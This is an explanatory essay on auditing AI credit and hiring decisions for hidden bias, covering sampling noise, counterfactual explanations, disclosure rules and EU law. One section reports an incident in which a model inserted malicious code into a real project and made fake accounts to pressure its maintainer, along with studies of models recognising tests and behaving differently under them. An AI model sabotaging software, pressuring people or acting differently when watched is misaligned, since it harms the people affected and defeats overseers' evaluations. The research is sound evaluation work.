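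Testing each of the 20 attributes on 80 applicants takes 1,600 tests. Also testing every pair and triple raises the total to 108,000, which a program can still run. Testing every possible combination would take about 84 million.

### When the same input gets different answers

Language models often give different answers to the same input. If a model approves a borderline applicant in 80% of runs, two runs on her unchanged application will disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. An auditor who runs the original and an edited version once each would therefore see the decision change in 32% of such tests, even if the edit had no effect.

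Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured this kind of variation by asking two small OpenAI models 50 times which of two responses to a question was better, for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict. The figure was no more than about 5% for half of the questions, but it reached 56% for one, which was possible because the models could also declare a tie. It took an average of 11 runs for the majority verdict to have a 95% chance of matching that of all 50 runs. Some of the variation came from the order of the two responses, which Yagubyan shuffled between runs. Setting the temperature to zero, which is supposed to remove randomness, reduced the variation but didn't eliminate it.

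*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that a model's next-word probabilities varied negligibly between runs on the same prompt when they were near 0 or 1, but significantly when they were between 0.2 and 0.8. This is a problem for auditors because a hidden attribute with a small effect flips only borderline decisions, which are also the ones most affected by noise.

The 3.7-point effect of religion is therefore much harder to establish than the figure of 80 tests suggests. It is a net shift, and Arcuschin and colleagues found that the two decisions differed in 5% to 20% of pairs, so one flip in 80 tests shows nothing. For an 80% chance of showing that flips in one direction outnumber the others, at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs roughly

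7.85 × (share of pairs that differ) / (net shift)²

pairs of applications. That is about 1,150 if 20% of the pairs differ and about 290 if 5% do.

An auditor checking a single applicant's case has to run each version of the application many times and compare the approval rates. Karvonen and colleagues also compared rates, and they chose strict thresholds. They counted an edit as having an effect only if it changed the rate of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it changed the rate by at most 15. With 30 runs of each version, the margin of error on the difference can be as large as 25 points, so only large effects can be detected reliably. Running the original application, its 20 single edits and its 190 double edits 30 times each already takes 6,330 runs for one person.

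### Controls for the edit and for the audit

An auditor can't tell from repeated runs whether the model reacted to gender or just to a change in wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers changed. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, 14.1% changed. The difference was about seven questions, well within chance. They then revisited a published study that had found medical models sensitive to patients' gender and to writing style. When they compared each edit with a paraphrase that changed about as much of the text, only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant effect.

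Equal flip rates don't prove that gender is harmless, though, because paraphrases may flip decisions equally often in both directions while a change of gender may flip them mostly in one. Yang and colleagues tested the direction of the changes on a task of guessing occupations from short biographies and found a small but clear gender bias. They also found that comparing the model's probabilities was far more sensitive than counting flips, since a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85 doesn't change the decision. An auditor can compare probabilities only if the company discloses them.

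An auditor who finds nothing needs to know what the audit could have detected. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The applications differed only in names that signalled race and gender. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant after correction for multiple tests.

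They then planted disparities of known size in the patient rankings to see whether their analysis would recover them. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 rank positions as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the margin of error for the smaller gap included zero. The audit could therefore have missed gaps of 0.067 positions, the size an earlier study had reported. Vohra and Ravikiran had to add 12,000 candidate placements to rule out a penalty that large in hiring, and they couldn't rule it out for loans or emergency patients.

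A candidate's position in the list mattered at least as much as any measured racial difference. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions. In a side test with reworded instructions, Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower, but the two groups of names had been attached to different applications, and the gap nearly disappeared when they were compared on the same applications. Without this check, an auditor might have accused the models of a bias that came from her own sampling.

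### Auditors who see only decisions and explanations

Applicants and journalists usually can't run the model. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares them to guests outside a nightclub. The bouncer turns a man away because of his skin colour but tells him it was because of his white shoes. The man can confirm that his shoes are white and that he was turned away, but not that the club has a rule about shoes.

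One explanation cannot show whether a reason was omitted, because some harmless rule would also have refused the same person. Half of all possible harmless rules would have, since each can be paired with another that makes the opposite decision about everyone, and one of the two refuses him. A company can therefore decide with a biased model, find a harmless model that gives the same result for this one person, and explain the harmless one. Le Merrer and Trédan do this with decision trees, which sort cases through a series of questions, by removing the questions about sensitive attributes.

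If a bouncer says he refused a man because of his white shoes, but another man in white shoes gets in, white shoes can't have been a sufficient reason for the refusal. Conclusive evidence of bias is a contradictory pair, meaning two people who match on every permissible attribute but get different decisions. Such a pair exists for every biased model and for no model that uses only permissible attributes.

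A contradictory pair exposes the bias, because only a forbidden attribute can account for the difference between the two decisions. The counterfactual explanation "With black shoes, you would have got in" may still be true of the first man, even if the bouncer admits other people in white shoes. Outsiders therefore learn more from comparing decisions than from checking explanations.

To find out how common such pairs are, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on the German Credit data and exchanged sensitive attributes between real profiles. Exchanging all four attributes (employment, age, foreign status, and sex combined with marital status) changed 4.25% of decisions. Exchanging only sex and marital status changed 0.27%. Reaching 99% confidence takes 107 pairs in the first case and 1,704 in the second. The paper gives 160 and 2,555, but those figures correspond to 99.9%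 confidence. That many checks is a lot for one applicant but not for an auditor with a program, unless the company limits her queries or blocks her.

Severe discrimination is easier to find. Under a common American rule of thumb, a selection process is suspect if one group's success rate is less than 80% of another's. Suppose a lender approves 50% of men and 40% of women, and would still have approved all of those women if they had been men. Changing gender then flips 10% of decisions, and 29 tests have a 95% chance of finding a flip. If the lender approves only 5% of men and 4% of women, the ratio is still 80%, but the flip rate is 1%, and it takes 299 tests to have the same chance.

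People who can't submit invented applications have to find a contradictory pair among themselves. If the 20 yes-or-no answers on the earlier form are independent and evenly split, and one of them is gender, two random applicants match on the other 19 with a probability of 1 in 524,288. Half of the matching pairs differ in gender, and if gender flips 3.7% of decisions, 3.7% of those pairs will be contradictory. About 7,500 applicants would have to pool their records to expect one contradictory pair. Real answers are correlated, which makes matches more common, but numerical answers such as income make exact matches much rarer.

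### Why random cases can require a billion people

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies explanations that consist of a region and a simple rule that is supposed to hold inside it. For example, a bank might say that it refuses people with an income below 45 and less than three years of employment. The auditor receives random cases with their decisions and explanations. To check an explanation, she needs other cases in its region, and the smaller the region, the longer she has to wait for them.

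They prove that the number of cases needed to estimate how often such explanations fail is roughly inversely proportional to the share of cases each explanation covers. They also give a procedure that needs no more cases than this, apart from factors that depend on the desired accuracy. If each explanation covers one applicant in 1,000, the auditor must collect about 1,000 applicants to find each additional one that a given explanation covers.

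A geometric example shows how small the share can become. Imagine three spheres, one inside another, with a third of all cases on each. The model refuses everyone on the middle sphere and approves everyone else. An explanation for a person on the outer sphere consists of a ball around that person and a flat boundary inside it that separates approvals from refusals. In a large ball, the spheres curve too much for a flat boundary to separate them. In a small one, the boundary can work, but the ball contains hardly anybody. With d features, the explanation either gets at least a sixth of the cases in its ball wrong or covers a share of at most

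3^(1−d)

With five features, an accurate explanation covers at most one case in 81. With 20, it covers at most one in 3^19 (about 1.16 billion), so the auditor needs to check on the order of a billion cases.

The spheres are an artificial example, chosen because flat boundaries fit them badly. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that explanations for tables with few features can cover enough cases to be audited. Calling a counterfactual explanation minimal also makes a claim about a whole region, because it means that no input closer to the applicant changes the decision. Outsiders who check this with random cases again have too few people inside the region.

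The bound applies only to auditors who can't choose their inputs. An auditor who can run the model doesn't need a billion applicants, because she can make up applicants inside the region and see what the model decides. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never guarantee that explanations are trustworthy, and that only a third party with more access might be able to. Users can still expose a biased model if they happen to find a contradictory pair.

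Other results show that this freedom helps but has limits. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026), an auditor works with the model's owner and a program that generates test cases. If she can control the program's random choices rather than accept whatever cases it produces, the number she needs falls to about its square root, for example from a million to a thousand. But *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proves that even when the owner is honest and the auditor picks every query, she needs more queries as the group comparisons she has to learn become more complex.

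### What honest explanations save

Honest explanations can let an auditor use far fewer queries. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies how many queries an auditor needs to find out whether a model ever responds to a given attribute. For a linear model such as the lender's, one query is enough if the company returns the closest counterfactual by straight-line distance. The shortest route to the decision boundary changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so an attribute that stays the same has a weight of zero.

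The lender's weights are 1 for each thousand dollars of income, 5 for each year of employment and 10 for being male. The woman who scores 50 is 10 points short. If gender could take any value between 0 for a woman and 1 for a man, her closest counterfactual would be $79 more income, 0.40 more years of employment and a gender value of 0.79. This would be useless as advice, but with income measured in thousands, the three changes are in the ratio 1 : 5 : 10 and so reveal the whole rule. The theorem assumes that features can vary freely like this, but a real form would not allow a fractional change in gender.

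A selected counterfactual leads the auditor to the wrong conclusion, as well as wasting the query. Suppose the lender returns the closest counterfactual that leaves gender unchanged, which is $385 more income and 1.92 more years. It is valid and its changes have the correct ratio of 1 : 5, so the auditor would conclude that gender has no weight. If she asked about other women, the answers would have the same ratio and seem to confirm her conclusion.

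For decision trees, Yadav and colleagues use explanations that list the questions the model asked on its way to a decision. If gender isn't on the list, the auditor changes another answer so that the next case takes a different branch. These are the average numbers of queries it took to discover that gender mattered:

| Dataset and tree depth | Nodes in the tree | Nodes that ask about gender | Queries with honest explanations | Queries with random tests |
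|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 9 | 188 | 3 | 11 | 248 |
| Adult, 15 | 1,158 | 31 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit default, 9 | 234 | 3 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit default, 15 | 1,030 | 20 | 54 | 905 |

The savings are large, but they depend on the company listing every question. If it cut gender out of the lists, as in the attack by Le Merrer and Trédan, the auditor could explore many branches without seeing gender mentioned. The random tests would still work, because the auditor uses only the decisions, not the explanations, to see what changed.

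The auditor could try to verify the explanations first. To check a counterfactual, Yadav and colleagues suggest trying random inputs that are closer to the applicant than the reported one. If one of these flips the decision, it becomes the new estimate of the closest counterfactual, and the search continues within that smaller distance. The lender's reported counterfactual is 1.96 units from the applicant, while changing gender alone is a move of 1 unit, so the auditor could find the omission. With many features, though, random inputs may miss such a change.

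Some explanations describe a region where the decision hardly ever changes. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these aren't worth the effort of verifying if the company is likely to lie. Checking a stated error rate to within 3.7 percentage points takes about 1,350 samples by the formula they use, whereas 80 paired tests would find an attribute that flips 3.7% of decisions. They also point out that no number of queries will reveal that a company is answering them all with a model other than the one it really uses.

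## Rules that take the choice of counterfactual away from the model

An auditor needs fewer checks if someone other than the provider chooses which counterfactuals the provider must report. A regulator could fix the selection procedure in advance or require an answer about every attribute on a list. The regulator could also have the auditor draw edits at random once the explanation is final, or pay an opponent to look for an edit that changes the model's output but that the explanation left out. Researchers have studied parts of these rules separately, but no published study seems to have compared them on a model that hides a reason.

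### Fixing the procedure in advance

Hinns and colleagues prefer limiting the provider's options beforehand to looking for cherry-picking afterwards. They want providers to disclose all parameter settings, all random seeds and the computing budget of the search. The budget should be a number of model runs or search steps, since a time limit lets a faster computer try more candidates. If the search involves chance, a policy should set the seeds or specify how to combine the results from several. For high-stakes industries such as banking, they want shared standards for the criterion, the permitted changes, the kinds of model and the search method.

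Under such a standard, a bank couldn't switch to straight-line distance after seeing that it ranks a convenient explanation first. The regulator should also draw the seeds after the bank has fixed its model, because a bank that knew them during training could build many models and keep one whose explanations under those seeds never mention gender.

Rerunning the declared procedure can confirm that it produces the reported explanation, but not whether the bank tried other procedures first. A standard that requires the smallest change that flips the decision can itself keep gender out of the explanation, if its distance measure places women and men far enough apart. The regulator, rather than the bank, chooses that measure and can at least do so in public.

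For a language model that explains itself, the regulator could fix the wording of the question, the number of answers and a rule for choosing among the valid ones. But a model that never mentions gender would meet all three requirements.

### Requiring an answer on every listed attribute

A list of attributes avoids the ranking problem. The provider has to report the effect of each attribute on the list, such as gender, age or ethnicity, and the regulator treats a missing answer as an admission that the attribute mattered.

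Economists have studied why this can work. Suppose four lenders give men 0, 5, 10 and 15 extra points. Each can prove its number, and the regulator restricts a lender more severely the larger it believes the number to be. If all four keep quiet, the regulator expects 7.5 points from each, so the lender with 0 does better by proving its number. The regulator then expects 10 from each of the remaining three, so the lender with 5 does the same. The regulator now expects 12.5 from each of the last two, so the lender with 10 also proves its number. The regulator can then infer that the remaining lender gives 15.

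This process is called unravelling, and its standard sources are two 1981 papers, Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*. In Milgrom's version, a salesman knows several facts about a product. He may withhold any of them but can't misstate them, and his report can be exact or so vague that it rules nothing out. The buyer assumes that any fact the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. A regulator who reasoned like this buyer would take "gender plays a minor role" to mean the largest effect that "minor" could cover.

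The result requires that disclosure costs nothing and that the buyer can detect withholding. In another version of the model, the salesman reports what helps him and withholds the rest. A loan applicant who is told only about income is in a similar position to the buyer in that version, because she doesn't know what else the bank could have told her. The list solves this by making every omission visible.

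The provider must also know the answer, and the regulator must know that it does. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), unravelling fails in models where the sender may have no evidence and can't prove that it has none. A language model that answers from self-knowledge alone may plausibly lack evidence, since such models predict their own behaviour poorly, but a bank can get the evidence by changing the attribute and running the model again. The regulator should therefore ask for the results of runs rather than the model's description of its own behaviour. The cost of a few extra runs shouldn't prevent disclosure. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that full disclosure can survive costs that are small relative to its benefits, although partial disclosure may also be a possible outcome.

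Pass-or-fail audits are a more serious problem. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies receivers with only a few possible actions, a limit that can let senders withhold information. Suppose the regulator passes any lender from which it expects at most 10 extra points for men. If all four lenders keep quiet, it expects 7.5 from each and passes them all, so none has a reason to disclose its number. If the regulator instead announces beforehand that it will fail any lender that keeps quiet, the lenders with 0, 5 and 10 prove their numbers and pass, and the lender with 15 fails.

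The question the list asks about each attribute also matters. A bank can't prove with any number of test runs that gender never affects its decisions, but it can answer a question about one applicant. For the woman with an income of 35 and two years of employment, "Would you have approved her as a man?" is a poor question, because the truthful answer is no. A better question is what income she would have needed as a woman and as a man. The answers are 50 and 40, and under the lender's rule an auditor can confirm them with four runs, at 50 and 49 for a woman and at 40 and 39 for a man.

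A provider can defeat the rule by admitting that every attribute mattered. This is the safest answer if the rule penalizes silence but not admissions, and the auditor learns nothing from it. She can prevent this by accepting an admission only if it comes with an edit that changes the result. The list of attributes can also miss proxies. If a model's output depends on the languages on a CV, which can indicate ethnicity, the provider could still truthfully report that a field labelled "ethnicity" has no effect.

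### Drawing the edits after the explanation is final

If a provider knows which edits the auditor will run, its explanation only has to be right about those edits. The auditor can avoid this by drawing the edits after she collects the explanation. She then runs each edited input in a new conversation.

Suppose the lender explains that it approves anyone whose income plus five points per year of employment reaches 60. The auditor happens to draw "male" for the woman scoring 50. The stated rule predicts a refusal and the model approves, so the explanation is false. But if the lender says only that an income of 50 would have been enough, no draw can contradict it. Having the auditor draw the counterfactuals therefore works only if the provider must commit to a complete statement, such as a list of every attribute that can change the decision within a stated distance. Leaving gender off that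 list would then imply that gender has no effect, which changing one applicant's gender can refute.

The draw has to be unpredictable, but some edits can be more likely than others. The auditor could announce that half of her edits will involve a protected attribute and that many will change two attributes at once. She needs the two-attribute edits for the woman who scores 45. Because the explanation doesn't influence the draw, the provider can't protect a factor by calling it unimportant, as it could in the payoff experiments of Zhang and colleagues.

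The provider also has to keep the same model throughout. A bank could give the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the model file, which would reveal any later change to the file but wouldn't prove that the bank uses that file for its customers. A small random sample can also favour the bank, because it easily misses an effect that appears in few cases.

### Paying an opponent to find the omitted flip

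Most random draws test edits that nobody suspects, whereas an opponent can test the likely omissions first. The opponent needs only one counterexample to win, so the rules have to define what counts as one, because almost any explanation leaves out some flip. For example, "income 80 and ten years" is not an omission if the bank has already reported "income 50". A flip should count if it ranks higher under the agreed criterion, or if it shows that a listed attribute has an effect that the bank denied.

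The closest formal result is in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022). In their system, Merlin selects a few features of the input, and Arthur has to classify the input from those alone. Morgana selects features meant to make Arthur choose the wrong class. Arthur isn't told which of the two selected the features, and can answer "Don't know".

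Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur can develop a code. Suppose pictures of boats and islands all contain both sea and sky. Merlin can send the sea from every boat picture and the sky from every island picture, and Arthur will learn to classify every picture correctly from features that reveal nothing about boats or islands. Morgana breaks the code by sending the sky from a boat picture. Arthur then learns to answer "Don't know" to sea and sky, so Merlin has to send something that appears only in pictures of boats.

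Wäldchen and colleagues tested this on a case much like the lender's. They used census data with 12 features, trained the system to accept only men, and let Merlin send one feature, with a penalty if that feature was sex. Without Morgana, Merlin learned to send education for men and working hours for women. The explanations therefore showed only education or working hours, but Arthur could infer the person's sex from which one Merlin sent. When Morgana was included in training and the penalty was moderate, Merlin went back to sending sex. When the penalty was heavy, he hid it, but accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance, so the system had stopped discriminating.

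The guarantee concerns precision, the average probability that another case with the selected feature belongs to the same class. Let ε_c be the highest error rate in either class when Merlin selects, and ε_s the highest rate at which Morgana fools Arthur. If the two classes are equally common,

precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − rε_s / (1 − ε_c + rε_s), where r = κ/α

Here α compares Morgana's success rate with Merlin's on cases where she can use one of his persuasive features. κ measures how far a set of features can be spread over many cases in one class but concentrated in a few cases in the other. With both error rates at 5%, the guaranteed precision is 90% if r is 1, 71% if r is 6, and 56% if r is 12, which is hardly better than guessing.

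An invented set of 14 pictures, for which κ is 6, shows why κ matters. In one class, six pictures each show a different fruit, and a seventh shows six kinds of fish. In the other class, six pictures each show one of those kinds of fish, and a seventh shows all six fruits. Arthur can treat any fruit as a sign of the first class and any fish as a sign of the second, and Morgana can fool him on only two pictures. Yet each fruit appears once in each class, so seeing a banana doesn't help identify the class. Wäldchen and colleagues can't yet confirm that κ is small for a real dataset, though in their tests on handwritten digits the measured precision always stayed above the guaranteed level.

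The researchers propose that an auditor bring her own Morgana to test a company's hiring system. This would work only if her Morgana is about as capable as the company's Merlin and the company uses a model that decides from a few selected features, which rules out most existing models. The method guarantees only that the selected features are informative, so they could still be proxies for a protected trait. When the researchers put marital status and relationship back into the data, Merlin could use them to signal sex.

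For ordinary counterfactual explanations, an opponent's failure to find anything gives no such guarantee. A lender that knows the opponent's search method can train its model to mislead that search, and investigators in auditing games often missed behaviours that researchers had planted. The auditor can estimate the opponent's strength by planting omissions and counting how many the opponent finds.

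### Models that recognise the test

All these rules depend on the model treating a test input as it would treat a real one. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models detect evaluations, points out that recognizing a test can distort results in either direction. A model may behave well because it thinks it is being tested, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has consequences.

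The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran into this problem after an incident in one of its cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then ran eight models through 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5.

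That looks like progress, but the newer models' reasoning also mentioned much more often that somebody might be testing their alignment, meaning whether they act as intended. Mythos 5's reasoning did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't say whether the newer models are better aligned or just better at recognising the test. An auditor who found no effect of gender in a new model could face the same doubt.

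The researchers also replayed the original incident from a summary of the model's earlier work, adding facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually stated, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it continued the task instead of being asked, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 additions. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked despite stating that the attack would do harm. This gap between answers and actions depended on the question, and it was clear in only three models when the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real. Still, the gap is a good reason to settle each item on an attribute list by running the decision itself instead of asking the model about it.

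Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that when reasoning models said they were being tested, this had little effect on their behaviour. It also cites Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activations to make it behave during tests as it did with real users, but an auditor needs access to the model's internals to do this.

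More realistic tests help. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that, in a simulated deployment of GPT-5.2, three measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their levels in real use. Loan and hiring audits can be even closer to real use, because the auditor can take a real application, change one detail and submit it through the usual channel. The bank could also run every application twice, once as written and once with the other gender, then toss a coin after both runs to determine which decision counts. The model could not then reliably tell a test from a real case, unless the edit looked odd.

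### What EU law asks of an explanation

European law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, but it doesn't prescribe which counterfactual they should get. In the leading case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in C-203/22, summarised in its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), that the General Data Protection Regulation requires the company to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. The court said it "could" be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the information to the authority or court,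 which then decides how much the customer may see.

The court doesn't say which variation a company should report, so "income 50" would be an acceptable example. But the company must also explain which data it used. A lender that gives men ten extra points and mentions only income hasn't described the procedure it applied, even if its counterfactual is valid. An applicant would still need some way to discover the omission.

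Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers significant decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those for hiring and credit scoring. It doesn't require a counterfactual or rank the possible ones, so the company still has considerable freedom to decide what the "main elements" were.

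It is uncertain when people can start using this right. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, states that the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 still stands and that the 2026 amendments postpone only certain obligations and categories of system. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for Annex III systems. Article 86 is not one of the duties imposed on these systems, which suggests that it applies from August 2026, but it covers only decisions that rely on them. Applicants can therefore count on the right only from December 2027.
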